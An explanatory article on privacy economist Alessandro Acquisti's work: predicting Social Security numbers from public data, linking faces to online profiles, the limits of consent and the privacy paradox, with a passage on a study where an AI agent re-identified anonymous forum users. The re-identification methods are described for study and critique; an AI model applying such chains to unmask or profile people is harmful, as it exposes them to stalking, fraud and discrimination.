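# Alessandro Acquisti on machine-learning inference and consumer data

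## Who is Alessandro Acquisti, and what does he say about AI and personal data?

Alessandro Acquisti is a privacy economist who studies what people gain and lose when firms and governments collect data about them, and how they decide what to reveal. He is a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management and previously taught at Carnegie Mellon University. In experiments there, he and his colleagues used students' faces and public social media profiles to guess sensitive facts about them, including parts of their US Social Security numbers. He concludes from such work that computers can infer private facts from data that looks harmless, and that people cannot protect themselves by reading privacy notices and choosing settings.

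Alessandro Acquisti studied economics in Rome, Dublin and London before taking a doctorate in information management and systems at the University of California, Berkeley, according to ExpertFile's directory profile, *Alessandro Acquisti*. He said in Krass's *Research Group Probes the Challenges of Digital Privacy* (2025), an interview for MIT, that his dissertation was already about the economics of privacy. He moved to MIT in July 2025 and leads the Data, Markets and Privacy research group there. In one of the group's projects, a field experiment begun in May 2025, volunteers install browser extensions and phone apps. The software records what they do online and either exposes them to tracking and targeted advertising or shields them from both.

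### Inference and machine learning

Suppose a woman installs a running app. She discloses her age and weight by typing them in. Her phone then logs where and when she runs, which the firm observes. From the logs, the firm can work out her home address, because most runs start and end there, or an injury or a pregnancy, because the runs get shorter and then stop. These are inferred data. Inference here means using other data to derive a fact that a person did not disclose, usually as a probability. She may have agreed to the logging without knowing that anyone has drawn these conclusions, some of which may be wrong.

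In *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads* (2023), Acquisti observed that leaked jogging patterns might lead to new training tips, unwanted advertising or, for an officer in a war zone, death. He was referring to a former submarine commander killed in the Russian city of Krasnodar, whose running app may have revealed his movements.

This kind of guesswork is older than machine learning. In 2009 Acquisti and his colleague Ralph Gross predicted Social Security numbers with regression, a standard technique that fits a curve to known cases and uses it to estimate unknown ones. As he recounted in *Privacy In The Digital Age* (2011), an essay for Canada's privacy commissioner, they combined students' birth details from Facebook with a government file of dead people's numbers. They got the first five digits right on a single attempt for 6.3% of the students, while a blind guess would succeed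 roughly once in 100,000 tries. The method worked because the researchers knew that the government had assigned the numbers much less randomly than people believed, so a birthplace and a birth date revealed a good deal about the number.

Machine learning is software that finds statistical patterns in example data and applies them to new cases, without needing to be told beforehand which details matter or why. A programmer supplies records of many people whose trait is already known. In the simplest version, the software calculates a weight for each item in the records, adds up the weights for a stranger and returns a probability. The computer scientist Jennifer Golbeck discussed the subject with Acquisti in TED's *What are you revealing online?* (2014). An earlier TED talk of hers had made widely known other researchers' finding that liking a page for curly fries was among the best indicators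 of high intelligence on Facebook. Golbeck also described systems that infer personality from how often a person writes "I" rather than "we", and a student project at MIT that inferred people's sexual orientation only from what their friends had disclosed. An analyst using regression could have tested any of these clues, but would have had little reason to think of them.

In his testimony and lectures, Acquisti has mostly spoken of data mining, statistical inference and face recognition, terms that predate the current talk of AI.

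### The economics of privacy

Economists first took up privacy in the late 1970s, and the early work was largely hostile to it. Richard Posner and George Stigler belonged to the Chicago School, a tradition that trusts markets and distrusts regulation. In Acquisti's summary, Posner treated privacy as the concealment of information, mainly discreditable information. A job applicant who is careless or disloyal has a reason to hide it. If the law helps the applicant do so, the employer cannot tell good applicants from bad ones and sometimes hires the wrong person. The applicant gains, the employer and better candidates lose, and the labour market works less efficiently. Posner also saw no reason to doubt that people can judge for themselves how much their private information matters, and he expected that it would often matter little.

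Jack Hirshleifer replied in 1980 that privacy was about autonomy within society, of which secrecy was only a part. Hal Varian made a narrower objection in 1996, which Acquisti repeated to Raphael Bostic, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, in the bank's April 2019 podcast *Speaking Publicly on Privacy*. A shopper may want a merchant to know what she likes, since she then gets better offers, but she will not want the merchant to know the most she would pay, since the merchant could charge exactly that. She hides her maximum price to save money, not because it is discreditable.

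Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz responded to Posner in 2006 using his own criterion, efficiency. If people expect a medical result to become public, some will skip the test, and then nobody has the information. So a lack of privacy can also make everyone worse off, and which effect is larger depends on the case.

Acquisti grants that most economists no longer think privacy is about having something to hide. But he objects that much of their empirical research, including some of his own, still follows Posner in treating privacy as restricted information and measuring the resulting losses. His example is a 2022 study of electronic records that let clinics trace patients with HIV. The study treats patients' refusal to be traced as privacy and examines how many lives are lost as a result. Acquisti thinks these patients have too little privacy. In his view, they refuse because they do not trust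 the clinic to keep their records confidential, and better protection would bring them in. The study did not test this interpretation, but he cites evidence from genetic testing, where state laws that gave people control over who else saw their results encouraged them to take the test.

The dispute rests on a distinction that Acquisti drew in *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2012, and credited to the economist Joseph Farrell. Privacy is partly an intermediate good, which people value for its consequences, such as avoiding the financial losses of identity theft. It is also a final good, which people value for its own sake, since constant surveillance is unpleasant even if nothing comes of it. A car dealer who infers a customer's credit score as she walks in, and uses a psychological profile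 to push her towards a high price, harms her privacy as an intermediate good. If she merely dislikes the thought that the dealer could do so, she loses privacy as a final good, and that loss doesn't appear in the price she pays.

By 2023 Acquisti was also arguing that a person can suffer serious harm from a leak whether or not she cares about privacy or saw the harm coming, so her stated or revealed preferences are a poor guide to how much a leak could hurt her. The harms are also hard to add up. Online trackers can slow a web page by as much as a quarter of a second, a tiny harm that affects nearly everyone. At the other extreme, prosecutors in Mississippi charged a woman with murder in 2017 after a failed pregnancy and drew heavily on her search history; she spent time in jail before the case was dismissed. Acquisti calls this the aggregation problem, and it is his main explanation for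 why economists, who like a single measure, have studied the costs of protecting data more than the harms of exposing it.

### His position, from 2011 to 2026

Acquisti has made the same three-step public argument for well over a decade. The first step is that any personal information can become sensitive. He said this almost word for word at the TEDGlobal conference in June 2013, in a talk that TED publishes as *What will a future without secrets look like?* (2013) and that also circulates as *Why privacy matters*. The same claim appears on a slide from a lecture Acquisti (2016) gave in Baltimore.

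Acquisti had explained the mechanism to the senators a year before the TED talk. Face recognition links an unknown face to a named profile, which supplies details such as interests, a home town or a date of birth. Statistical methods use those details to guess something the profile does not contain, and that guess is then linked to the original face. Acquisti called sensitive facts inferred this way "personally predictable information". Each step can be wrong, so adding steps makes the result less reliable. If two independent steps are each right half the time, the result is correct a quarter of the time. Acquisti acknowledged to the TED audience that the accuracy "keeps getting worse" along the way. He was claiming that such inferences are possible, without specifying how often they occur.

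Acquisti also argues that individual choice offers limited protection. In the 2014 TED conversation, he pointed out that people cannot know what a piece of information will reveal when they disclose it, because researchers may later find that combining it with another piece predicts something sensitive. He called individual responsibility important but "not sufficient". He told Bostic at the Atlanta Fed that the American system of notice and consent is "broken". Under that system, a firm may use personal data once it has told people how it will do so and they have agreed. Asked for tips, he mentioned encryption and secure messaging but hesitated to recommend that everyone use them. Each new protection prompts a new method of tracking, he said, and consumers can hardly win that race. The 2023 paper sums up the problem in one sentence: "One cannot optimize for something they neither know nor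 control."

Acquisti argues that rules and technology must do what individuals cannot. He was already calling for "direct policy intervention" in 2011. He told the Senate that industry self-regulation was unlikely to strike a balance, and listed options including explicit consent for face matching and moratoriums on particular uses. At TED he stressed that the technical means to protect privacy already exist, from anonymous browsing to methods for analysing data without exposing individuals. He suggested that they remain obscure because they shift costs and revenues between the firms that hold data and the people it describes. He also spoke at a 2026 workshop of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. In October of that year, in MIT Sloan's *Data or privacy?*, he disputed the conventional view that a world with more data and a world with more privacy have "almost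 antithetical outcomes".

Acquisti is much surer of the problem than of the solution. When Bostic pressed him on what form intervention should take, he said he did not have an answer. That individuals fail to manage their data does not show that a regulator would manage it better, and Acquisti wrote in 2023 that regulators, like consumers, must weigh costs and benefits that nobody can yet measure. He replies that harm which is hard to measure is still harm. That is fair, but it gives a legislator little help in choosing between rules.

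He nevertheless told Bostic that he was "absolutely optimistic". He reasoned that people in all cultures seem to need privacy and will find ways to get it, whether by leaving social media or by using protective tools. This is slightly at odds with his view that consumers cannot win the race against trackers.

### Google's AI council and large language models

Acquisti's most direct involvement in AI governance was his brief appointment to a council of outside advisers on AI ethics, which Google set up in late March 2019. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* named him among the first members and gave face recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples of issues the council would consider. On 30 March he announced on Twitter that he would not serve. He wrote that he was devoted to research on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI,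 but "I don't believe this is the right forum for me" (quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council*, 2019).

It is unclear whether Acquisti had first accepted the seat on Google's AI ethics council. Google presented him as a member, but Biometric Update's *Google cancels AI ethics council plans following controversy* reported that he had declined an invitation. His reasons for not serving are also unclear. By 1 April, 855 Google employees had signed a letter of protest, chiefly against the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The message that the press quoted from Acquisti mentioned neither James nor the protest, and The Japan Times' *Google's new external AI ethics council said already falling apart* (2019) reported that he did not respond to a request for comment. Google closed the council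 soon afterwards. He was probably not refusing to deal with Google in general, since the company had earlier helped to fund his research on tools that nudge people towards privacy choices they will not regret.

Acquisti has said very little on record about large language models, the machine-learning systems trained on text that can answer questions and draw conclusions from what people write. In October 2025 he told Krass that privacy problems had surfaced in a new setting every few years, first with cookies, then social media, then behavioral advertising, "until the main issue today", which he named as large language models and privacy. He did not say which problem he had in mind. His one concrete comment in that interview was that people who use ChatGPT for free give up their data in exchange, and that nobody fully understands whether the exchange is fair.

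Other recent sources add almost nothing. The law professor Daniel Solove posted a video interview with Acquisti, *The Economics of Privacy* (2026), on 28 October 2026. He listed its topics as the privacy paradox (the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do), the value of personal data, attitudes and behaviors, and the impact of laws, but not AI. The interview is almost certainly a year older than the post, because Solove's catalogue of interviews, *Solove on Tech*, has one with the same description under 30 October 2025. The MIT group's website, *Data, Markets and Privacy*, features a paper on how language models change web traffic. The October 2026 MIT Sloan article mentions generative AI as one of the benefits that organisations can draw from freely flowing data. Acquisti's argument about inference extends easily to a chatbot that reads years of someone's messages, but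 he does not apply it that way in any of these remarks.

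## How much can a computer infer from a face?

In the experiments behind Acquisti's Senate testimony and TED talk, the computer used the face only to find a named profile and learned almost nothing from the face itself. It then guessed the person's Social Security number using the method of the 2009 study, to which Acquisti and his colleagues added face recognition two years later.

### Predicting Social Security numbers

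The US government created Social Security numbers to track workers' earnings. Banks and other firms later began to treat them as proof of identity, so a thief who knows someone's number may be able to borrow money in that person's name. Until June 2011, the first three digits reflected the state in the applicant's mailing address, according to the Social Security Administration's *Structure of the Social Security Number (SSN)* (2011), and the agency issued the remaining digits in a largely regular order. Investigators had already used what they knew of this pattern to catch impostors whose numbers could not be genuine. In *Predicting Social Security numbers from public data*, Acquisti and Gross (2009) asked whether the time and place of an application would reveal the number.

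From 1989, a federal programme that spread across the country let parents apply for a baby's Social Security number while registering the birth. The programme was meant to prevent fraud, but it also made a birth date a better guide to the number than it is when people apply at different ages. Anyone who knew when and where a child was born now knew roughly when and where the application was made.

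Acquisti and Gross tested their predictions of Social Security numbers on more than half a million records of people who had died. They got the first five digits right on the first attempt for 44% of those born between 1989 and 2003, against 7% of those born between 1973 and 1988. Small states were easier because they had fewer births, so the numbers advanced more slowly. The rate was 90% for people born in Vermont in 1995 and 2% for people born in California in 1980. The last four digits were much harder to predict. Even with 1,000 attempts per person, they found the whole number for only 8.5% of the younger group. Acquisti and Gross acknowledged that a thief would therefore have needed a bank or website that allowed repeated guesses.

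A Social Security Administration spokesman called the idea that Acquisti had cracked a code "a dramatic exaggeration", according to Discover's *Researchers Guess Social Security Numbers From Public Data*, and added that the agency was already planning to assign numbers randomly for unrelated reasons. In *Social Security Numbers are Not Random*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2009) saw no new insecurity, since the numbers were never really secret and anyone who wanted a million of them would do better to break into a database. That is a good objection to the study as a warning about mass theft, but it is less effective against Acquisti's broader point about what harmless-looking details can reveal.

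The Social Security Administration has assigned numbers randomly since 25 June 2011, but existing holders kept their old ones, according to its *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?* So in late 2026, most Americans with random numbers are 15 or younger. The people whose numbers were easiest to predict, born between 1989 and 2003, are now in their twenties and thirties.

### From a face to a name

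Re-identification means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record to a named person. Acquisti, Gross and Fred Stutzman first tried it with faces on a popular American dating site, where members use pseudonyms. They first presented this experiment and two others in 2011, and gave the details in *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (2014). They collected 5,818 dating profiles from one city and about 278,000 Facebook profiles of people who seemed to live there. They took the Facebook photos from a search engine, without logging in to Facebook. Commercial face-recognition software then compared over 500 million pairs of faces in about 15 hours and picked the closest Facebook face for each dating profile.

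The researchers did not know the dating-site members' identities, so they could not check the matches directly. They recruited people to judge whether the two photos in each pair showed the same person, with at least five judges per pair. For 369 profiles, or 6.3%, at least two thirds of the judges saw a definite or likely match. The figure of about 10% that Acquisti gave the Senate also counts profiles on which only a simple majority agreed, for a total of 610. Some of these matches may be lookalikes, but many members of the dating site probably had no Facebook profile in the collection, so even perfect software could not have found them.

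The second experiment had a better check, because the subjects could confirm the result themselves. Over two weekdays on a college campus, 93 people sat for three webcam photos and then filled in a survey on another laptop. Meanwhile the software compared their photos with pictures from the college's Facebook network, and a later page of the survey showed them the closest matches. A third of them recognised themselves. When the researchers repeated the search with a larger set, of 353,234 faces, three independent graders all agreed on a match for 31% of the subjects. The researchers found one man in a photo on a friend's profile, although he had told them beforehand that his privacy settings would stop them from finding him.

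The graders counted a success if the right photo was among the ten best candidates, and the subjects also chose from a list, so the software alone would have done worse. This matters for a system that acts automatically, but much less for a stalker, who can easily look through ten photos.

### The chain from face to secret

Acquisti told the Senate that sensitive data becomes linked to an anonymous face through a "transitive property" of personal information. The term comes from mathematics, where if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c, and the chain can be as long as one likes. Here the links are only probable, and the chance that the whole chain holds is

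P(right profile) × P(right details, given the right profile) × P(right guess, given the right details).

Each step can fail. The software may pick a lookalike. The right profile may omit the person's home town or give a false birthday, and a search for the name may return somebody else who shares it. Even if every detail is correct, the final guess is only a statistical prediction. A mistake at the start is especially misleading because the later steps then use a stranger's records and produce an answer that looks just as plausible. If someone checks the matches, they can catch some errors, such as a student's face matched to the profile of a 60-year-old.

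The third experiment tested the whole process, from identifying a face to predicting personal information. Seven months after the campus study, the researchers emailed the 29 subjects whom they had identified and whose birth details they had found, and 18 completed a new survey. Acquisti and colleagues had guessed five interests for each of them from their Facebook profiles, and about 75% were right. They correctly predicted the first five digits of the Social Security number for three of the 18 within two attempts, and for five of them within four attempts.

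Those five people are the "27% of subjects" on the slide Acquisti showed at TED. The percentage leaves out everyone for whom an earlier step had failed. If all 29 had replied and the predictions had worked equally well for them, the researchers would have got the digits right for about eight of the 93 people photographed, or 9%. The sample is also tiny, so the 95% confidence interval for five out of 18 runs from about an eighth to a half. Still, the result is far better than chance, since two random guesses would succeed about 0.003% of the time.

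The researchers also built an iPhone app that went through the same steps in real time and displayed a predicted name and Social Security number over the person's face. They demonstrated it at a security conference in August 2011 and never released it. They published no success rate for the app, but it was probably much less accurate than the experiments. When several people shared a name, for instance, the app chose one from the state where the phone was.

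### Searching a whole country

The experiments covered one city and one college. In 2012 Acquisti told the senators that the results did not yet scale to the American population, and gave four reasons. On the same hardware, comparing one face with photos of 280 million US residents aged 14 or over would take more than four hours. A search that large would turn up many people who look alike. Poor light, facial hair and turned heads made the software less accurate. Finally, there might not be a usable photo of everyone.

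The number of false matches grows in proportion to the size of the database. Suppose the software mistakes one person for another once in every million comparisons. Among the 353,234 faces of the campus study, it would make about one false match in every three searches. Among 280 million faces, it would make about 280 false matches in every search, and at most one person on the list would be the right one. A stricter threshold for what counts as a match removes some of the wrong faces but also makes the software more likely to miss the right one. Brian Martin, who directed biometric research at the face-recognition company MorphoTrust, told the same hearing that this is why a human almost always checks the results.

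Acquisti called these limits "transient, not systemic". He noted that error rates were halving about every two years, and expected real-time face recognition on a mass scale to become feasible and affordable "within a few years". Martin doubted that accuracy on good photos would keep improving as fast as it had in the previous decade, but he expected substantial progress on bad ones over the next couple of decades.

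Acquisti's forecast has held up well on accuracy. In a 2010 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported in Communications of the ACM, the best commercial software found the right person among 1.6 million mug shots 93% of the time. By 2018, NIST was reporting error rates below 0.2% on good portraits among 12 million people. The tests are not identical, but a fall from 7% to 0.2% is a 35-fold improvement in eight years, on a much larger database. If the error rate had halved every two years, the improvement would have been 16-fold.

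Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle. In 2025, ROC, an American face-recognition company, announced that in NIST's tests its software had searched 12 million faces in 1.45 seconds. At that speed, searching 280 million faces would take about 34 seconds.

False matches have also become much rarer. *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (ID Tech Wire, 2024) describes results that NIST published in July 2024 for software from the Japanese company NEC. The software missed the right person in 0.15% of searches, with its threshold set so that only one in 1,000 searches for someone outside the database would return a false match. If the database held 12 million people, that is about one false match in 12 billion comparisons. At that rate, a search of 280 million faces would produce a false match about once in 43 searches, compared with 280 in every search in the example above.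 The real rate would probably be higher, because a whole country contains many twins and siblings.

Bad photos remain a problem. In 2019 NIST reported that for at least 5% of images, the software often ranked the right person first but with a score so low that only a human could tell a true match from a false one. It attributed most of the remaining errors to ageing, facial injuries and poor image quality. Vendors are still making progress. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), for example, says it has cut its errors on visa and border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. But these are mostly photos taken for identification, and it is much harder to identify a stranger seen briefly across a dark street.

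### Face search engines and smart glasses

The remaining limit was the supply of photos. Acquisti expected social networks to assemble the largest collections, and in 2014 he and his co-authors suggested that search engines might one day index faces as they index text. Specialised companies now do this. PimEyes lets the public upload a photo and find web pages that show a similar face. Clearview AI sells police forces access to a database of billions of photos taken from the web.

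In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built I-XRAY, a system to identify people seen through Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. The glasses streamed video to a computer, which picked out faces and looked them up on PimEyes, a face search engine. A large language model worked out a likely name from the pages that came back, and people-search websites supplied details such as a home address and phone number. The students tried the system on strangers and published a video, but did not release the code. I-XRAY follows almost the same steps as the iPhone app of 2011, but the students did not have to collect any photos themselves. The video shows that the system can work, but not how often it misidentifies people.

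At TED in 2013, Acquisti asked the audience to imagine strangers looking at them through Google's smart glasses and inferring "anything else which may be known about you". Meta has since built face recognition for its own glasses but has not released it. In early June 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) relayed a WIRED report that the phone app for the glasses contained code for a feature called NameTag, which did not appear to be switched on. *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the code could match faces only with profiles stored on the phone, so it was much narrower than a search of the web. Meta called the feature "purely exploratory". It removed the code a day after WIRED's report, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin,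 2026). By October, regulators in several countries had moved from warnings about smart glasses to restrictions, according to *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* (Kimery, 2026).

Acquisti was therefore right that the technical limits would mostly fade, although "within a few years" was optimistic for a device that an ordinary person could wear. Law and public opinion now seem to be the main things keeping face recognition out of mainstream glasses. He partly anticipated this in 2012, when he told the senators that fear of consumers' reactions was holding firms back more than the technology was. He also said that Facebook had repeatedly withdrawn unpopular features and brought them back later. It is unclear whether Meta will do the same with NameTag.

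### Identifying people from what they write

Other researchers have shown that a chain of inference can also start from text. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each person's posts, removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent, a language model that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the users, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and declined to guess in most of the others, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

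Lermen and colleagues point out that these people were easier to identify than most, because someone who links to a LinkedIn profile is not trying to stay anonymous. A second test used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent named 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not fully verify this.

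They also tested a more controlled method, in which language models match accounts from a fixed set. When tuned so that 99% of its matches were correct, the method linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, while an older technique without language models linked 0.1%. At the same precision, it linked only 2.8% of the accounts of people who discussed films in different Reddit communities. In both tests, they assumed that the right account was always in the set, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

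Lermen and colleagues argue that the main change is in the time required. A skilled investigator could have followed the same clues, but the work would have taken hours per person instead of the agent's minutes, so the investigator would have reserved it for important targets.

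## Why does Acquisti think consent and control are not enough?

At TED in 2013, Acquisti described an advertising experiment that he and his colleagues had not yet finished. A firm with a woman's list of Facebook friends could use software to work out which two she likes most and blend their faces into one, which would then recommend a product to her. Earlier studies had found that people respond well to such composites but do not recognise the faces in them, even their own.

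Acquisti often makes two objections to consent together, and both apply here. The first concerns inference. The woman never said which friends she likes most, so she cannot have agreed to the use of that fact. The second concerns behavior. The advertisement influences her without her noticing, and it would do so even if she had named her favorite friends herself, so this objection would hold without machine learning. The difference matters because a better notice might help people choose more carefully, but it cannot describe an inference that nobody has thought of yet.

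### Facts that people never disclosed

The best-known example of an unwelcome inference comes from the American retailer Target. *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) retells it from a 2012 New York Times article. Target used an algorithm to identify pregnant customers before they started buying baby products, based on purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. The shoppers knew that Target could see what they bought, but did not know that it could deduce a pregnancy from those purchases.

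A shopper knowingly shares what she buys, but she may not know when face recognition is used on her. Acquisti told the Senate in 2012 that a camera can capture a face from a distance without the person's consent or knowledge. She can replace a stolen password, but permanently changing her face would be very difficult. Her face also links her online profiles to the places where she walks, shops and protests.

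Other people's choices can expose a consumer too. Economists call this an externality, a harm that one person's choice does to others who had no say in it. In 2012, Facebook let people tag their friends in photos unless the friends had opted out. Klik, a phone app from the company Face.com, asked its users to pick the right name from a list of possible matches. Each answer could improve the software's model of somebody else's face, even if that person had never heard of Klik. Likewise, Acquisti's team found one man through a friend's photo despite his own privacy settings.

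Solove argues that AI inference undermines privacy law in two ways. It defeats notices, because a firm can tell people what data it collects and then infer facts it never told them about. It also defeats the special protection that many laws give to sensitive data, such as health or religion. Software can often infer a person's religion from where she lives and what she eats, so a firm can get around a law that protects only explicit records of religion. But if the law also covers any data from which a firm could guess religion, almost all data becomes sensitive, including addresses and grocery receipts.

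Acquisti similarly claims that any personal information can become sensitive, but mainly as a warning about disclosure. Solove applies the idea to the legal categories themselves and concludes that many privacy laws are becoming nearly impossible to comply with. Solove is also more critical of consent. Acquisti told the TED audience that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. Solove calls individual control "a complete farce" once firms can readily make inferences, and thinks lawmakers should stop relying on it.

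Solove's logic applies even without recent AI, as the Target story shows, but AI makes the problem larger. He cites an overview of 327 studies in which researchers inferred traits ranging from age and income to health and sexual orientation.

### Notices, defaults and delayed costs

The behavioral argument applies even to facts that people disclose themselves. In one experiment, Acquisti and his colleagues asked students about their behavior on campus, including whether they had ever cheated on an exam. They told some students that only other students would see their answers, and told the rest that faculty would see them too. The students who expected faculty to read their answers disclosed much less. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a 15-second delay between this notice and the questions, the two groups disclosed the same amount, even though faculty would still see one group's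 answers.

In *Uninformed Consent* (2018), a doctoral dissertation on privacy notices, Adjerid reports that simple notices can make people more careful under some conditions, but that small changes can manipulate or eliminate the effect. In *Gone in 15 Seconds* (2013), Acquisti, Adjerid and Brandimarte conclude that making notices simpler and controls easier to use might still not improve people's decisions. Acquisti did not tell the TED audience how many students took part in the delay experiment or what their disclosure rates were. In a small sample, an effect can seem to vanish when it has only become too weak to detect. Students answering a survey may also pay less attention than people deciding whether to share their medical records.

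Outside the laboratory, few people read the notice at all. In *Privacy and Behavioral Economics* (2022), Acquisti, Laura Brandimarte and George Loewenstein cite an estimate that Americans would lose time worth $781 billion a year if they read the privacy policy of every site they visited. Nearly half of the policies in one sample used language too difficult for most internet users. In a survey, 62% of respondents wrongly believed that a site with a privacy policy could not share their data without permission, so the notice gave them a false sense of protection.

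Control can backfire in a similar way. In another experiment, researchers gave some participants more explicit control over whether and how their personal information would be published. These participants shared more sensitive information, with a wider audience, than those with less control. People seem to feel safer when they have control and so take more risks, much as a driver might speed up after putting on a seat belt.

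Many people keep whatever setting the firm has chosen. Acquisti and his colleagues followed Facebook members at Carnegie Mellon for several years and found that they became more private. The share who showed their date of birth to everyone fell from 86% in 2005 to 22% in 2009. Facebook then changed its default settings for some details, including a member's high school, but not for birthdays. The share of profiles that publicly named a high school roughly doubled between 2009 and 2010, while birthdays stayed mostly hidden. This is good evidence that defaults strongly affect what people share, because the same people's sharing of two similar details changed so differently over the same period.

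Finally, the benefits of disclosure usually come at once and the harms come later, if at all. In his 2004 paper *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification*, Acquisti used economic models of self-control to explain why this matters. Suppose a website offers a shopper $2 off in return for her purchase history, and sharing it will eventually cost her $3 in higher prices. If she gives anything in the future half the weight of anything today, the $3 feels like $1.50, and she accepts. If someone asks her about the same offer a month in advance, both amounts lie in the future and feel like $1 and $1.50. She says she will refuse, but when the month has passed the discount is immediate, and she takes it.

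### The privacy paradox

The shopper in this example means it when she says she will refuse, yet her behavior suggests that she does not care. This is an example of the privacy paradox. In an early study, Acquisti and Gross compared Facebook members' survey answers with their profiles. Even among the members most worried about strangers learning such personal details, 48% publicly displayed their sexual orientation, 47% their political views and 21% their partner's name.

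In *Secrets and Likes* (2020), Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein reject the idea that people's behavior, rather than what they say, shows how much privacy they really want. They argue in *The Drive for Privacy and the Difficulty of Achieving It* (2021), a version for an Italian website, that this idea confuses what people want with what they can get. People lower their voices, draw their curtains and keep separate email accounts so routinely that nobody counts these habits as protecting privacy. By 2007, 72% of Americans had put their phone numbers on a national list to block telemarketing calls. In a 2013 survey, 86% of American adults said they had tried to remove or hide traces of what they did online.

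But their attempts often fail. Among people who had tried private browsing, two thirds overestimated how much it protected them. Protection also gets rapidly harder and more expensive as people seek more of it. Anyone can leave a Social Security number off a Facebook page, but hiding from most online trackers takes constant effort and money. And as more people join a service that collects data, staying away becomes harder for everyone else because their friends are there. Acquisti and colleagues conclude that people care about privacy and act to protect it, but can hardly secure even the level that would be good for them by acting individually.

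The evidence that people care about privacy is convincing, but it is weaker on how much they care. Joining the telemarketing opt-out list was easy, and far fewer people took more demanding steps, such as using a virtual private network to hide their internet traffic. This fits both the view that protection is too difficult and the view that most people care a little about privacy but stop protecting it when doing so becomes a nuisance.

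One of Acquisti's experiments suggests that people may not place a stable value on privacy. He and his colleagues gave shoppers at a mall either a $10 gift card that nobody could trace to them or a $12 card that recorded their purchases under their names, then let them swap. Everyone faced the same choice between $2 and anonymity, but 52.1% of those who started with the anonymous card ended up with it, compared with 9.7% of those who started with the other card. People apparently value privacy much more when they already have it. If so, they will seem less concerned about privacy in a market where tracking is the default than they would if privacy were the default.

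### The job applicant who never finds out

People usually learn from bad decisions, but only if they can see the consequences. In *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*, Acquisti and Fong (2016) tested what happens when employers can look up personal facts that an applicant left off his résumé. They invented four male applicants: one Muslim, one Christian, one gay and one straight. In 2013 the researchers applied for more than 4,000 jobs across the United States, sending each employer an application from only one of the four.

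All four men had equivalent qualifications, including a master's degree in information systems, and the same profile photo. The Muslim and the Christian were called Adam, and the other two were called Mike. The researchers checked beforehand that the surnames did not reveal religion or sexual orientation. Only the men's Facebook profiles showed these traits, and the applications did not link to the profiles. An employer could therefore react to the traits only after searching for the applicant's name. Acquisti and Fong estimated from Google and LinkedIn statistics that at least 10% of employers searched, and probably about 29%.

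Employers invited the gay and straight applicants to interview at almost the same rate, 10.7% and 10.6%. The results for the other two applicants depended on where the employer was.

| Employers | Christian applicant invited | Muslim applicant invited |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 12.6% | 11.0% |
| Democratic counties | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| Republican counties | 22.6% | 6.3% |
| Ten most Republican states | 17.3% | 2.3% |

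The national difference was not statistically significant, but the differences in Republican counties and states were. Part of the gap came from employers favouring the Christian applicant, since he also did better in Republican counties than the gay and straight applicants, whose profiles did not mention religion. Acquisti and Fong (2020) reported the same overall pattern in the published study.

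The size of the gap is uncertain because few of the employers were in Republican areas. In the ten most Republican states, the Christian candidate received nine invitations from 52 employers and the Muslim candidate received one from 44. Acquisti and Fong had reason to expect more bias there, because surveys had found more negative attitudes to Muslims among Republicans. But they also tested whether bias was stronger in places with older residents or fewer Muslims, and found no consistent pattern. At TED in June 2013, while the researchers were still sending applications, Acquisti said that discrimination "was happening through social media for equally skilled candidates". The finished study supports that claim for some employers, but not for American employers in general.

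An applicant who lost an interview this way would have had almost no chance of finding out. About 69% of the applications received no reply, so a Muslim applicant rejected for his religion would usually have heard nothing, like most other applicants. The researchers could detect the bias only by comparing large numbers of applications. US law bars all but the smallest firms from asking applicants about their religion, but an employer can look it up without asking.

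No machine learning was involved, and the employers did not have to infer the applicant's religion, because he had stated it on his profile. He could have hidden it, but Acquisti and Fong point out that this also has risks. If most applicants have open profiles, an employer may take a closed one as a sign that the applicant is hiding something. He would also lose the chance to show his professional strengths.

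### Objections

Many people may value the services more than the data. Someone using a search engine, for example, may reasonably care more about getting useful answers at once than about who sees her queries. Acquisti and colleagues call it a valid counterpoint that people may want more privacy than is good for them, given how much society gains from data. They reply that other firms may take most of the gains, and that some of the most important harms, such as a loss of freedom or dignity, have no price. The gift-card experiment shows that market behavior is a poor measure of what privacy is worth, but it does not show that the true value is higher. About nine in ten of the shoppers who started with the traceable card preferred to keep the extra $2.

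This objection is more effective against the behavioral argument than against the inference argument, because a user can weigh a service against the data she knows she is giving up, but not against a conclusion she does not expect anyone to draw.

Inferences are also often wrong. Solove cites research that used Facebook likes to infer race with 95% accuracy and party affiliation with 85%, but drug use with only 65%. Suppose one person in ten uses drugs, and software classifies 65% of users and 65% of non-users correctly. Among 1,000 people, it would correctly flag 65 of the 100 users and wrongly flag 315 of the 900 non-users. Only about 17% of the people it flagged would use drugs. Such a weak inference reveals little about any one person, which is a fair reply to the fear of a world without secrets. But an employer who believes the software could still treat the 315 non-users as drug users.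 They did not consent to the inference, and they cannot correct it if they never learn of it.

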